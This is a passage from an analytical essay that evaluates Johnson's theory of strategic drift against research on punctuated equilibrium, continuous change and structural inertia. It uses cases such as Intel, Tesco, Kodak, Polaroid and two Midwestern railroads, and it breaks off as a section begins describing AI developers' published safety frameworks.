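Johnson's first interviews, in 1980, were well timed because the managers could not have known how the next three years would turn out. Their accounts of the early 1970s are less reliable. Those events were up to ten years old by then, and people who know what happened next tend to remember the warnings as clearer than they were, or forget that they ignored them. The industry history would have helped Johnson check dates and decisions, but not what a manager had privately thought of a competitor in 1972.

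Close study of one firm can show how drift works. Here it showed that managers had research and reinterpreted it, and that they hired outsiders and then lost them, neither of which would appear in a table of profits. The case is also a fair counterexample to the claim that small steps reliably keep a firm in touch with its market.

Johnson's account is weaker as an explanation of the fall in profits. Britain was in recession in 1980 and 1981, and a chain selling to young working men might have lost sales whatever its managers believed. Rival retailers recovered at about the same time, which suggests that the recession was not the whole cause. But interviews with managers cannot show how much of the loss came from the recession and how much from the managers' beliefs.

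One company and two comparisons from the same industry also cannot show how common drift is. Research on the wider pattern, in which organisations stay stable for long periods and then change fundamentally, had the same gap for years. Romanelli and Tushman (1994) still described it as an unanswered question how often organisations transform themselves in that way.

Testing whether a strong paradigm causes drift would also require studying companies that had one and still kept up with their markets. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Achieving Successful Strategic Transformation* describes companies that changed strategy while their performance held steady, often because a second group of senior executives had anticipated drift. Johnson says nearly every firm has a paradigm to some degree. If these companies had one too, a paradigm alone is not enough to make a firm drift.

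## Does a drifting firm change only after a crisis?

Johnson thinks that a drifting firm will usually need a crisis before it changes fundamentally. In his 1992 paper, he says that people in a firm may accept such a change if they widely agree it is needed, or if there is a significant trigger, such as a slump in performance or a major move by a competitor. Wide agreement is unlikely in a drifting firm, because managers who share the old beliefs see no reason to give up the strategy, so the firm will usually need the trigger.

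A crisis can lead a firm to change when a market report did not, because it removes several of the managers' defences at once. A bank's refusal to lend is harder to reinterpret than a survey. Managers can no longer cite last year's savings as proof that the old approach works. The senior managers who built their careers on that approach may also lose their authority or their jobs.

People may then accept that the old direction was wrong and still disagree about the new one, which is why Johnson expects a period of flux. Suppose the lawnmower firm's sales of petrol mowers have collapsed. The finance director wants to buy a battery company, the engine designers want to make one last luxury petrol model, and the board gives each of them half the money. Neither project can succeed on half a budget, and the firm keeps losing money. A firm that waits for a crisis may therefore become willing to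 change only when it no longer has the money to do it, and transformation is itself risky.

Firms may change more often after a crisis without changing only after one. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 firms are drifting. Over the next ten years, 40 have a crisis, and 10 of those transform themselves. Of the 60 without a crisis, 6 transform themselves. A crisis raises the chance of transformation from 10 to 25 per cent, yet 6 of the 16 transformations happen without one, and 30 of the 40 firms in crisis don't transform. A researcher who studied only the 16 transformed firms would find a crisis in most of their histories but would miss the 30 firms that had a crisis and didn't transform. To test Johnson's expectation, a researcher has to follow a set of firms whether or not they have a crisis or transform themselves.

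### Long stability and short upheaval

In 1985, the American researchers Michael Tushman and Elaine Romanelli proposed a theory that resembles Johnson's graph. They took its name, punctuated equilibrium, from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who had argued that species stay much the same for long periods and then change in short bursts. In their theory, a firm spends most of its life making small changes that suit its existing structure and activities. Pressure for a larger change builds up, and the firm resists it until it no longer can, or until some event sets off the change. The firm then changes almost everything in a short time.

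Punctuated equilibrium describes the pattern of change, whereas Johnson mainly wants to explain its cause. A firm in a long quiet period might be drifting, or it might be well suited to a market that is also quiet. Evidence of punctuated equilibrium would therefore support the sequence in Johnson's graph without showing that managers' shared beliefs caused it.

In *Organizational Transformation as Punctuated Equilibrium*, Romanelli and Tushman (1994) tested the theory on American producers of minicomputers, which were smaller and cheaper than mainframes. They found that a large majority of transformations happened quickly and affected most or all of a firm's activities, and that small changes did not accumulate into fundamental ones.

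If Quinn's small steps regularly added up to large changes, some firms should have gradually acquired a new strategy, a new structure and a new group in power. Few of the minicomputer makers seem to have done so. This supports Johnson's side of the argument better than his own case studies do, because the evidence comes from a group of firms in one industry rather than from a company already known to be in trouble.

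The result depends on what counts as rapid. Suppose the lawnmower firm sets up a battery division in year 1, reorganises its factories around it in year 3 and replaces the engine designers on its board in year 5. A researcher who requires all three changes to fall within two years would record a series of separate steps, while one who allows six years would record a single transformation. The choice of period can therefore determine whether the same history supports Quinn or Tushman.

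Romanelli and Tushman report that major changes in the environment and the arrival of a new chief executive influenced transformation. They do not list poor performance as an influence. It might still have mattered indirectly, since boards often replace a chief executive when results are bad. But chief executives also retire, and a successor may be willing to drop a strategy that is still making money.

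Wischnevsky and Damanpour (2005), in *Punctuated Equilibrium Model of Organizational Transformation*, repeated the test in a calmer industry. They reconstructed the histories from 1975 to 1995 of 50 American bank holding companies (firms that own banks) and found that sudden and gradual transformations were both common. So the minicomputer result may be due as much to the minicomputer industry as to how organisations change in general. Minicomputers dated quickly, and a firm that changed one department at a time might have failed before it finished.

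The banks also provide the most direct evidence against the idea that crises bring about change. Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that a severe fall in performance made a transformation less likely. Johnson's model implies the opposite, though the two can be reconciled. Johnson thinks managers first respond to bad results by tightening controls, so a transformation might come years after the fall. A bank with heavy losses may also lack the capital to reorganise. Threat rigidity, described earlier, predicts that frightened managers will fall back on what they know. On any of these explanations, a firm cannot rely on a crisis to produce change.

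It is also unclear whether transformation is a separate kind of change. In *Incremental and Revolutionary Strategic Change*, Fornaciari, Lamont and colleagues (1993) followed 101 businesses over six years. Most changes of strategy were small and a few were very large, but the sizes in between also occurred. If that is typical, where to draw the line between Johnson's incremental and radical change is partly the researcher's choice. Some of the disagreement over whether firms transform themselves gradually may come from researchers drawing that line in different places.

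### Firms that change continuously

According to *The Art of Continuous Change* (Brown and Eisenhardt, 1997), Hewlett-Packard turned itself from a maker of instruments into a computer firm through a rapid succession of new products, without an abrupt break. Brown and Eisenhardt use the firm as a classic case of a kind of change that punctuated equilibrium leaves out. They argue that many firms in fast-moving industries change all the time, and that the ability to do so is part of how they compete.

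To find out how, they studied business units at nine computer companies between 1993 and 1995, when the internet was emerging and computing was converging with telecommunications. They concentrated on six units, three with successful sets of development projects and three without. The six happened to form three pairs with similar strategies, and one unit in each pair was successful. The researchers interviewed the people running individual projects and the executives above them, and attended meetings when they could.

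Success here meant that projects were on schedule, reached the market on time and met the market's needs, with few false starts or stop-gap products. At the three better units, more than 90 per cent of projects were on time. At one of the weaker units, which the researchers call Wanderer, no project reached the market on time.

Brown and Eisenhardt found three differences. Managers at the better units talked to one another a great deal, and they set clear responsibilities and priorities but otherwise left developers free to improvise. They explored the future through many cheap experiments, including trial products, alliances with other firms and the advice of futurists, instead of relying on one plan or waiting to react. They also moved from current projects to new ones at a regular rhythm. One interviewee said that a good manager looks for the next project while still working on the current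 one.

The regular rhythm matters most to whether a firm needs a crisis to change. If a firm replaces its products at set intervals, its managers have to think about what comes next even in a year of record profits. The variety of experiments may help too. The lawnmower firm ran a single trial, which its managers designed around their belief that batteries were for toys. If it had also formed an alliance with a battery maker and sold a trial model through supermarkets, its managers would have found it harder to explain away all the results in the same way.

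This is good evidence that some firms can change quickly without waiting for a collapse, but weaker evidence that they avoid drift, because a firm can deliver every product on schedule to a disappearing market. The people who judged the projects also worked on them, and two or three years is short compared with the decades over which Johnson thinks drift develops. The researchers also left the three middling units out of their comparison to sharpen the contrast, so the differences look clearer than they would across all nine.

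The closest thing to a test of drift is the comparison of two older companies, Titan and Saturn, that were moving from mainframes to client/server systems, in which a network of smaller computers shares the work. All ten of Titan's projects were on time, while Saturn struggled with the move. But both companies had already decided to leave mainframes when the researchers arrived, so the comparison shows how Titan carried out a large change better than Saturn, but not what persuaded either company to start.

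### Intel's exit from memory chips

Intel is a clearer example of a firm that began to change before its leaders decided that it should. It started out making memory chips, and its top managers still thought of it as a memory company in the early 1980s, when Japanese manufacturers were driving down prices. Robert Burgelman, a strategy researcher at Stanford, traced how Intel left the memory business. Brown and Eisenhardt cite his work when they argue that firms can transform themselves by continually changing their products.

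Intel's rule was to give factory capacity first to the products that earned the highest margin per wafer, the disc of silicon from which chips are cut. Middle managers applied this rule routinely. As memory prices fell, microprocessors earned more per wafer than memory chips, so the factories made more microprocessors and fewer memory chips. When Intel's leaders decided to abandon the main type of memory chip in the mid-1980s, it was already a small part of the business.

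Intel's leaders had an idea of the company that had fallen behind the market, but middle managers' small decisions kept its products fairly close to the market. The company's conduct would have looked like drift to anyone who compared it with the official strategy, but it was the reverse of drift in Johnson's sense. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a paradigm governs small steps as well as large ones.

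The difference between Foster Brothers and Intel came partly from their control systems. Foster Brothers' stock-control system recorded sales only of goods that the firm's own buyers had chosen. Intel shifted capacity under a rule that compared products by what customers would pay for them, whether or not its leaders liked the result.

Intel was also lucky that its new business had the higher margins. A rule like this protects a firm from its leaders' beliefs only when the new business is already more profitable than the old one, and new products often earn less at first than established ones. At the lawnmower firm, the same rule would have moved factory space from the battery model to the petrol engines.

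Intel did not avoid a crisis entirely, either. Its leaders made their formal decision when the memory business was losing money, and they then had to close factories and lay people off. But the middle managers had made the decision smaller, because the leaders were by then choosing whether to give up a minor product and had a larger business to fall back on.

### Three companies that changed while performing well

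Twenty years after his paper on managing change, Johnson returned to the question with George Yip and Manuel Hensmans. They looked for companies that had made a major change of strategy without first declining financially, and described the study in MIT Sloan Management Review in 2012.

The researchers started with 215 of the largest public companies in Britain and measured their performance from 1984 to 2003 by profit margin, three measures of return on the money invested, and cash flow as a share of revenue. They compared each company with others in its industry at home and abroad. Only 28 passed this test of long-term performance. The researchers then drew up a 20-year history of each of the 28 to see which had fundamentally changed their strategy. Most had not needed to, in some cases because their markets were relatively safe and stable. Just four companies, about 2 per cent of the original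 group, had both transformed themselves and performed well throughout.

That figure shows that companies rarely combine transformation with sustained high performance, not that 98 per cent of them need a crisis. Any company that declined would have failed the performance test, whether or not it then transformed itself. The 24 successful companies that kept their strategies mostly had no reason to change them. The rarity of the combination fits with O'Reilly and Tushman (2008), who draw on large studies in which few firms sustained superior performance.

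The researchers got access to the top managers of three of the four companies and compared each company with a similar one that had changed less. They interviewed 46 current and former chairmen, chief executives and other senior managers about events going back up to 40 years.

| Company that transformed | Source of internal disagreement | Accident that helped | Comparison company |
|---|---|---|---|
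| Tesco (supermarkets) | Members of the founding family fought one another in the boardroom, and later two groups of managers did the same | A price-cutting campaign in 1977 almost destroyed the company and forced the old leaders to give way | Sainsbury's lost market share to Tesco but kept its business model |
| Cadbury Schweppes (confectionery and drinks) | Cadbury had a Quaker tradition of candour, and its managers clashed with those of Schweppes after a merger in 1969 | A hostile takeover bid in 1987 raised the share price and spurred the leaders to sell off other businesses | Unilever's Dutch and British sides balanced their interests and avoided open conflict |
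| Smith & Nephew (medical devices) | "Textile traditionalists" opposed managers who wanted new businesses | The Asian currency crisis of the late 1990s wiped out 40 per cent of profits in 18 months | SSL International had no comparable tradition of challenge |

Johnson, Yip and Hensmans found two groups of senior managers in each of the three companies. The more senior group looked after the existing business. The other, usually younger, worked on alternatives and often saw that the company was at risk of drift. At Tesco, whose founder Jack Cohen believed in piling goods high and selling them cheap, this second group had been pressing for modern distribution since the 1960s. At both Tesco and Smith & Nephew, quarrels between the two groups became more respectful over time, and the companies came to treat disagreement as a normal part of making decisions. Managers at Sainsbury's, by contrast,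 regarded dissent as dangerous.

The younger group usually needed more than argument to win. It prepared its plans and waited for what the researchers call a "happy accident", an unexpected event that persuaded the doubters. Tesco's leaders had approved the 1977 price cuts as a limited operation. The extra trade overwhelmed them, and they handed control of strategy to Ian MacLaurin and David Malpas, who had wanted to modernise the company for years. At Smith & Nephew, Chris O'Donnell became chief executive in 1997 and asked for a clearer strategy. The researchers think he would probably have lost that argument if the Asian crisis had not followed.

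These events look much like the triggers in Johnson's earlier work. Most people would call it a crisis when a campaign nearly destroys a company, or when a company loses 40 per cent of its profits. Tesco's near-disaster also happened seven years before the period in which the researchers measured performance, so it could not count against the company. The three cases therefore suggest that a shock can lead to change before a company goes into a long decline, if some managers already have a plan and enough support to carry it out. While their companies were still healthy, these managers had done much of the arguing that Johnson's model places in the flux phase. The cases do not show that firms can change without a shock.

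Even that conclusion calls for caution. The researchers knew which companies had succeeded when they looked for the causes, and their witnesses were recalling events from decades before. An event also counts as a "happy accident" only if it led to a good outcome. Sainsbury's steady loss of customers to Tesco could have been one if its managers had made good use of it, but they did not, so it appears in the study simply as a problem. A fairer test would list the shocks at all six companies, regardless of what followed, and then compare how the managers responded to each.

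Besides their traditions, the successful companies differed from two of the comparison firms in their market position. Tesco, Cadbury Schweppes and Smith & Nephew saw themselves as seriously threatened by larger rivals, whereas Unilever and Sainsbury's dominated their markets. Dominic Cadbury, the former chairman of Cadbury Schweppes, thought it would be much harder to persuade a company of Unilever's size to think of itself as an endangered species. Internal arguments may have kept the smaller companies alert, or the threat from rivals may have made people willing to argue. The researchers wondered whether Tesco would lose its habits once it led the market.

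The three successful firms did not all stay independent. Cadbury Schweppes split its businesses in 2008, and Kraft bought the Cadbury part in 2010 at a premium of 50 per cent. The textbook version of Johnson's model lists takeover as one way a drifting firm can end, but a buyer may also want a company because it has done well.

### The evidence for Johnson's remedies

In 1992 Johnson offered managers several remedies for drift. He presented them as guidelines that followed from his theory, but he did not test them. Later research is more relevant to some of them than to others.

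The culture audit has the least support. Johnson argues that managers cannot challenge an assumption until someone has made it explicit, and that an ordinary planning meeting may never do so. But his three audits do not show that any of the firms behaved differently afterwards. An audit costs little and may give critics inside the firm a respectable occasion to speak, but showing that it prevents drift would require comparing firms that used it with similar firms that did not.

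The evidence is strongest for appointing outsiders, if the aim is simply to bring about a large change. Among the American banks, a new top executive with no previous connection to the company made a sudden transformation more likely. *Executive Succession and Organization Outcomes in Turbulent Environments* attributes this to new executives bringing different knowledge and changing how the senior team works together, which helps the team recognise and act on changes outside the firm. However, a board that already wants a transformation may choose an outsider for that reason, in which case the appointment is partly a sign of the change rather than its cause.

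It is less clear that the firm benefits. Wischnevsky and Damanpour found that sudden transformations had no significant effect on the banks' later performance. None of the three companies in the 2012 study had to hire its top leaders from outside, and the outsiders at the menswear retailer left before they achieved much. The evidence is more consistent under Johnson's broad definition of an outsider, which includes people inside the firm but outside its mainstream culture. Johnson, Yip and Hensmans say that the successful companies in effect developed their own outsiders by letting able managers experiment alongside their formal duties. These managers know the business and have allies in it, so they may be harder to drive out than newcomers.

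Johnson also recommended setting up ways for people to challenge the status quo. All three matched pairs in the 2012 study support this kind of licensed dissent, but the researchers drew the idea from those same pairs, so the pairs are not an independent test of it. The researchers' advice is more specific than Johnson's. They tell leaders to choose successors who may reject part of the company's heritage, and to design departments so that different views meet. Tesco, for example, moved the study of local populations from its property department to its marketing department. The researchers also insist that everyone should support a decision once the leaders have made it.

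Managers may find this hard to copy. At Tesco and Smith & Nephew, the tradition grew out of sometimes bitter conflicts, and people could see that dissenters sometimes won. The menswear retailer also allowed challenge, but only if the person being challenged felt comfortable. A chief executive who says dissent is welcome but never changes a decision because of it will probably get something closer to the retailer's version. The researchers believe, but have not shown, that companies can now build such traditions faster because they know what to aim for.

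The most questionable remedy is to exaggerate a threat. Johnson reports evidence that some chief executives invent or inflate bad news, such as poor internal figures or dangers from competitors, to make people question what they take for granted. He warns that such political manoeuvres can backfire unless employees also see an opportunity to help renew the firm.

Gilbert (2005), in *Unbundling the Structure of Inertia*, studied how newspapers responded to digital media, and his findings help explain why. He separates two kinds of inertia. A firm may fail to change what it invests in or the processes by which it uses those investments. When managers perceived a strong threat, they became more willing to spend money on the new medium but held more tightly to their established ways of working. A threatened newspaper might therefore pay for an expensive website and then run it like a printed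 paper. The menswear retailer did much the same when it moved into fashion, ordering new clothes but buying and selling them in the old way.

If fear makes firms spend more freely but does not change their habits, managers would need to work on the habits before they raise the alarm. MacIntosh and MacLean (1999), in *Conditioned Emergence*, recommend roughly this order. They borrow from the physics of systems far from equilibrium, where an old structure can break down and a new one can form according to a few simple rules. In their method, managers first identify and rewrite the firm's basic operating rules, then deliberately push the firm out of its stable state, and then encourage changes that fit the new rules and discourage those that do not. They accept that managers can influence only the broad type of organisation that results, not its details. They illustrate the method with two cases,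 which are too few to show that it works better than other methods.

The 2012 study gives managers little reason to exaggerate threats, since its three successful companies felt threatened by real, larger rivals. Inventing a threat also carries a risk that Johnson does not discuss. Employees who find out that the last alarm was false have good reason to ignore the next one, even if it is true.

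## Is drift a cause of failure or a label applied afterwards?

Researchers have mostly called firms "drifting" after those firms had run into trouble, which makes drift easy to offer as an explanation and hard to check. If a firm lost its customers, its strategy evidently did not suit them, so saying that it drifted may add little to saying that it failed. Johnson makes two further claims that need not be true of a failed firm: that the gap between its strategy and its environment opened while results still looked good, and that managers' shared beliefs kept it open.

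### The problem of hindsight

Whether an observer calls a firm's behaviour drift or focus depends on what the market did afterwards. If battery mowers had turned out to be a passing fashion, business schools might now teach the petrol lawnmower firm as an example of discipline, even though its managers would have held the same beliefs, run the same half-hearted trial and shelved the same factory. Researchers seldom write case studies of firms that held equally fixed beliefs and survived. If there are many such firms, fixed beliefs explain little about failure.

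A fair test would measure the gap before performance falls, without using profits. For the lawnmower firm, a researcher could compare what the whole market buys with what the firm sells. Suppose battery models rise from 5 to 30 per cent of all spending on mowers over four years, but only from 2 to 6 per cent of the firm's sales. The gap would have grown from 3 to 24 percentage points, and the researcher could report it even in a year of record profits.

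She would do this for every firm in the industry, including those that seem healthy, write down her predictions and wait perhaps ten years. Then she would compare firms that had started with similar profits and debts. If those with widening gaps failed more often, drift would be more than a label, because she measured it before anyone knew the outcome. To test Johnson's explanation too, she would need to record what the managers believed at the start and check whether those beliefs predicted which gaps widened. She might find that they did not, even if widening gaps did predict failure.

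Some firms also leave a gap on purpose. A company that decides to be the last maker of petrol mowers for professional gardeners would look badly adrift on this measure but might prosper for decades. The researcher would therefore have to know which customers each firm was trying to win.

None of the research described so far meets these conditions. The 2012 study of companies that changed while performing well, for instance, selected them by their performance. Some evidence suggests, though, that trouble begins early enough to measure. Barr, Stimpert and Huff (1992), in *Cognitive Change, Strategic Action, and Organizational Renewal*, cite earlier research in which failing firms showed significant weaknesses as much as ten years before bankruptcy. A favourable market had let their managers leave the weaknesses alone. But a weakness such as heavy debt might have nothing to do with an outdated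 strategy. The test could also compare firms that move early with firms that move late, since Barr and Huff (1997) report that firms under pressure vary a good deal in when they try to change strategy.

### Kodak and Polaroid

A firm can also see a change coming and still fail because the new business is a bad one. Many writers have treated Kodak, which built the first digital camera in 1975 and went bankrupt in 2012, as the standard case of a company that did not grasp what was happening. Vinokurova (2023), in *Kodak's Surprisingly Long Journey Towards Strategic Renewal*, notes that these writers tend to blame inertia and to portray Kodak as having underestimated the likelihood of technological change.

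Willy Shih, who ran Kodak's consumer digital business from 1997 to 2003, argues in *The Real Lessons From Kodak's Decline* (2016) that this story is wrong. He says senior managers constantly tracked how fast digital was replacing film. Their problem was that film had been an unusually good business. Making colour film meant coating a plastic base with as many as 24 layers of chemicals, in the dark, at 300 feet a minute. Only Fujifilm and Agfa-Gevaert could do it well enough to compete seriously with Kodak. A digital camera consisted largely of components that any good engineer could buy and assemble, so hundreds of companies entered the market and margins were low.

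Kodak also found it hard to make less film. Film has a limited shelf life, so the company could not make a large batch and store it for years. Shih remembers when a year's sales of one type fell below the amount in a single production roll. Smaller batches raised the cost per unit, and dropping a type pushed the photographers who used it towards digital. Meanwhile, the shops that had made large profits from developing film lost their reason to favour Kodak's products.

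Kodak also made large changes. Between the 1970s and the 1990s it invested billions of dollars in copiers, pharmaceuticals and digital photography. Shih's separate division won a leading share of the digital camera market, so Kodak closed much of the gap that its critics accuse it of ignoring. Smartphones then wiped out most of that market.

Even on Shih's account, mistaken beliefs may have played a part. He concedes that managers did not fully recognise how digital photography would affect printing, and a belief that people would keep wanting prints is the kind of assumption Johnson has in mind. Fuji, which faced the same collapse in film, applied its skills in chemistry and coating to other materials. Shih thinks Kodak's leaders would have found this hard to accept because it meant leaving a great consumer business. They may have been sensibly reluctant to give up billions in profit, or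 unable to imagine Kodak as anything but a photography company.

Shih was also one of the managers he defends, and he joined Kodak late. In a comment under Shih's article, Stephen Waybright, who worked at Kodak from 1983 to 1997, mostly on digital research and products, points to the years before Shih joined. Kodak's managers may have dismissed digital photography in 1987 even if they were watching it closely by 1997.

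Polaroid supports Johnson better. In *Capabilities, cognition, and inertia*, an in-depth study of the company's response to digital imaging, Tripsas and Gavetti (2000) found that managers' understanding of the world directed what the company searched for, and so influenced which capabilities it built. Vinokurova groups their work with research on managers who apply ideas from the old business, including its business model, to a new technology. Polaroid's old business relied on repeat sales of instant film. Managers who expected every camera to work that way could employ excellent digital engineers and still reject a product because it used no film.

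This is the loop in Johnson's theory, in which managers use the same beliefs to interpret a change and to choose a response. The study also came out the year before Polaroid's bankruptcy, so hindsight is less of a concern, although the company was already struggling. The study does not show that other beliefs would have saved Polaroid. If Shih is right about the profits in digital cameras, more open-minded managers would have led Polaroid into the same unprofitable industry.

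### The danger of large changes

Michael Hannan and John Freeman, two American sociologists, argued in 1984 that fundamental change itself threatens a firm's survival. *Organizational Inertia and Momentum* (Kelly and Amburgey, 1991) explains Hannan and Freeman's theory, which is called structural inertia. The theory gives a reason to doubt that a drifting firm should transform itself as soon as possible, a conclusion readers may draw from Johnson's graph.

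The argument starts from the premise that customers, investors and staff want an organisation that delivers what it promised and can account for its decisions. Eastern Airlines, for example, once brought out an aircraft for a single passenger because it had guaranteed everyone a seat on its shuttle. To be this dependable, an organisation has to work in much the same way from day to day, so it formalises its goals and standardises its routines. This makes the organisation harder to change, and its members defend the arrangements that protect their interests. Change disrupts reliability and so raises the risk of failure, at least for a time, which gives an advantage to organisations that resist it. In *The evolution of inertia*, Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll (2004) later derived formally that the median level of inertia in a closed population of organisations rises over time.

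The warning applies to changes to what Hannan and Freeman call an organisation's core, meaning its stated goals, forms of authority, main technology and broad marketing strategy. A merger with a similar company leaves the core alone, so it should do little harm. *Structural Inertia and Organizational Change Revisited I* (Hannan, Polos and Carroll, 2002) argues that an organisation's risk of death grows with the significance of the change and the time spent reorganising.

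Hannan and Freeman say that an organisation has high inertia when it reorganises much more slowly than its environment changes. This is similar to the widening gap between the two lines on Johnson's graph. But their theory does not require managers to be mistaken, because a chief executive might see the gap accurately and still be right not to close it.

*Resetting the Clock* (Amburgey, Kelly and Barnett, 1993) analysed 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper changed, its risk of failure rose immediately, and this effect then declined with time. The change also made another change of the same type more likely, and this effect also faded. The population was large and included newspapers that thrived as well as newspapers that died, so the result does not rest on a few memorable failures.

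An invented example shows when drifting might be the better choice. A firm that keeps drifting has a 2 per cent chance of failing in the first year, and that chance rises by 2 points each year. If it transforms now, it has a 25 per cent chance of failing in the first year and 3 per cent in each year after that.

| Chance of surviving | 5 years | 6 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps drifting | 73% | 64% | 31% |
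| Transforms now | 66% | 64% | 57% |

Drift is better for owners who care about the next five years, and transformation is better for those who care about the next ten. The calculation also assumes that the new strategy is good, because a firm gains nothing from the disruption if it ends up with an equally bad strategy. Barnett and Carroll's review *Organizational Change* makes a related distinction between how an organisation changes (process) and what it changes (content).

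If managers have done this calculation and decided to run the old business down, they are not drifting in Johnson's sense, because they have recognised the gap and chosen to accept it. An outsider looking at their sales and products might not be able to distinguish this from drift. Part of Kodak's handling of film looks like such a choice.

It remains uncertain how dangerous change is in general. Kelly and Amburgey tested the theory on American airlines from 1962 to 1985 and found that changes of strategy were unrelated to survival. They also cite a study of voluntary organisations in which changing the service area or sponsor increased the risk of failure, while changing the goals or structure did not.

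Part of the confusion may arise because struggling firms have more reason to change. Suppose there are 100 sound newspapers, of which 10 per cent will fail next year, and 100 weak ones, of which 30 per cent will fail, and that changing makes no difference to either group. If 10 sound papers and 60 weak ones change, 27 per cent of the changers fail, compared with 16 per cent of the rest. A researcher who could not tell sound papers from weak ones would conclude that change makes newspapers fail. The apparent effect could also fade over time, as the weakest papers failed first and left stronger ones behind.

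Beck, Brüderl and Woywode (2002), in *The Causes and Consequences of Organizational Change*, propose a remedy for part of this problem, which is to compare each firm with itself. Their model is

performance of firm *i* in year *t* = β × (1 if the firm has already changed, 0 if not) + α*ᵢ* + error

where α*ᵢ* is the firm's own usual level of performance and β is the effect of the change. When they applied such models to real data, the results differed dramatically from those of the standard models. The method works for profit or growth, which a researcher can observe every year. It does not work for survival, because a firm fails only once. The Finnish result is therefore a good reason to count the cost of transformation, but the size of that cost is much less certain than its direction.

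### Two railroads with different beliefs

Someone who defends small steps can accept that firms drift but blame their managers' beliefs rather than the small steps. Barr and colleagues offer the best evidence for this view. They studied two railroads in the American Midwest, the Chicago and North Western and the Rock Island, from 1949 to 1973. Over that period, railroads lost business to road hauliers and their share of traffic fell from 58 to 38 per cent. The two were roughly the same size, served similar territory and carried similar freight. The North Western survived, but the Rock Island went bankrupt in the mid-1970s.

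The researchers read each company's annual letters to shareholders, 50 in all, and mapped every statement of cause and effect in them. If managers wrote that freak weather had delayed the opening of the Great Lakes and so held up iron ore, the researchers drew a chain of arrows from the weather to the ore. The maps showed which causes the managers used to explain their results and how these changed from year to year.

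The Rock Island noticed the threat sooner than the researchers had expected. Its 1950 letter discussed competition from trucks, airlines, barges and pipelines. Its managers blamed nearly all of this competition on unfair government regulation, and by 1954 they were calling the loss of traffic temporary. From 1957 to 1961 they did not mention the threat from competitors. As Johnson would expect, the managers had explained away the change they noticed.

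The North Western's managers also began by blaming outside forces. In 1951 half the concepts in their letter concerned the weather, the government or the economy. They then revised their explanation a little at a time. They replaced individual snowstorms with "unfavourable weather" in general, and later dropped that too. By 1954 they were comparing the company unfavourably with its competitors. In 1956 about 70 per cent of the concepts concerned productivity, management and the company's own costs. The managers had once assumed that higher freight rates would bring in more revenue, but by 1958 they thought rates had to fall for the railroad to compete with trucks and barges.

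They acted on the new beliefs by cutting costs, improving the track and reducing passenger services. When costs stayed high, they went on revising their beliefs. They bought other railroads to get longer hauls, and later two chemical companies to cushion the railroad in bad years. *Organizational Change and Development* (Weick and Quinn, 1999) contrasts episodic change, which begins by unfreezing an organisation's settled ways, with continuous change. (This is Robert Quinn, not the author of logical incrementalism.) The North Western's thinking was closer to continuous change, because it never settled again.

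The Rock Island's managers kept their explanation until 1964, when the company had almost run out of money and its track was in poor condition. They then settled on one large remedy, a merger with the much stronger Union Pacific. By 1970 the whole letter was about either the merger or staying solvent until the authorities approved it. Barr and colleagues conclude that renewal by small steps, with plenty of trial and error, is better than waiting until the evidence clearly justifies a major effort.

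The profits of the two companies would have misled an investor for years.

| Operating income as a share of revenue | 1953 | 1956 | 1960 | 1962 | 1964 | 1967 | 1973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Western | 4.3% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 0.5% | 5.3% |
| Rock Island | 19.3% | 12.0% | 4.0% | 3.1% | 3.5% | −6.3% | −5.5% |

The Rock Island earned the higher margin in every year up to 1962, six years after the North Western's managers changed their minds. Some of that margin presumably came from spending too little on its track. The managers' explanations diverged well before the company with the outdated beliefs became the less profitable one, which is the sequence to look for in an advance test of Johnson's theory.

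However, Barr and colleagues chose the pair because they knew that one company had survived and the other had not, so the comparison did not test a prediction made in advance. It also covers only one pair, and the companies differed in important ways. The North Western was already poor in the early 1950s, so its managers could less easily believe that all was well. It also got a new chairman in 1956, Ben Heineman, a corporate lawyer who had never held a staff position at a railroad. The sharp change in that year's letter may reflect its new author more than a change in the managers' thinking, although the smaller revisions began before he arrived. The Rock Island had some reason to complain about the government, since its merger depended on official approval.

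Letters to shareholders are also public documents, and managers do not always publish what they think. Shih says that Kodak's managers avoided discussing the decline of film in public because they feared this would speed it up. A researcher who read only Kodak's letters might have mistaken that caution for ignorance. The North Western's managers, however, acted in line with their letters, which makes it more likely that they believed what they wrote.

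### What John Lewis adds to the defence

Defenders of Quinn can cite John Lewis, the employee-owned British retailer. *John Lewis Partnership lessons in logical incrementalism and organic growth* (2012) uses company documents and an interview with the chairman, Charlie Mayfield, to argue that a firm can carry out major strategic decisions by logical incrementalism. The company had grown without heavy borrowing in a very competitive market. Gradual change would suit an employee-owned firm for one of the reasons Quinn gave, since the employees need time to accept a new direction.

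The case gives only limited support to Quinn's argument. Quinn argued for both reaching decisions gradually and carrying them out gradually, but a firm can do one without the other. A board could choose a new strategy in one afternoon and spend five years introducing it. A chairman is also likely to describe his company's path as more deliberate than it was, which is Johnson's old complaint about managers who speak in Quinn's terms. And a study of a healthy company cannot show whether its small steps would keep it in touch with the market over the following decade.

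IEDP's *Lessons in Strategic Change* describes research on American railroads after deregulation, which found that survival depended on the sequence of a company's responses and not on any single choice. This fits Quinn's picture of strategy as a series of moves, each preparing for the next, but a well-ordered sequence can include very large moves.

### Whether incremental strategy has a characteristic failure

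Small steps do contribute something to drift, because managers can explain away a series of small disappointments more easily than the failure of one huge investment. To that extent, Johnson has identified a weakness in Quinn's method, and Quinn's reasons for the method do not resolve it.

But calling drift the characteristic failure of incremental strategy would require evidence that firms which change gradually drift more often than firms which make large moves. None of these studies compares the two, and the railroad cases suggest the opposite. The North Western revised its beliefs and its business in small steps and survived, while the Rock Island kept to one explanation and then staked everything on one merger. Where drift occurred, the managers' refusal to revise their beliefs seems to have done more harm than the size of their moves.

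If Quinn's supporters say that every drifting firm practised incrementalism improperly, no failure could count against the method. They would need to define proper practice beforehand. For example, before a trial begins, managers could write down which result would make them change course. The lawnmower firm's managers might agree to build the factory if a fifth of buyers under forty chose the battery model. A researcher could then follow firms that set and kept such conditions, and firms that did not, to see which lost touch with their markets.

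## Can a safety commitment drift in the way a strategy does?

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI models already publish safety frameworks. These documents set out in advance how a company will test its models for severe risks, which results should make it change course, and what it will do then. Examples are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. A safety commitment is one statement in a framework that binds the developer, strongly or weakly, to a practice.

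### What safety frameworks contain

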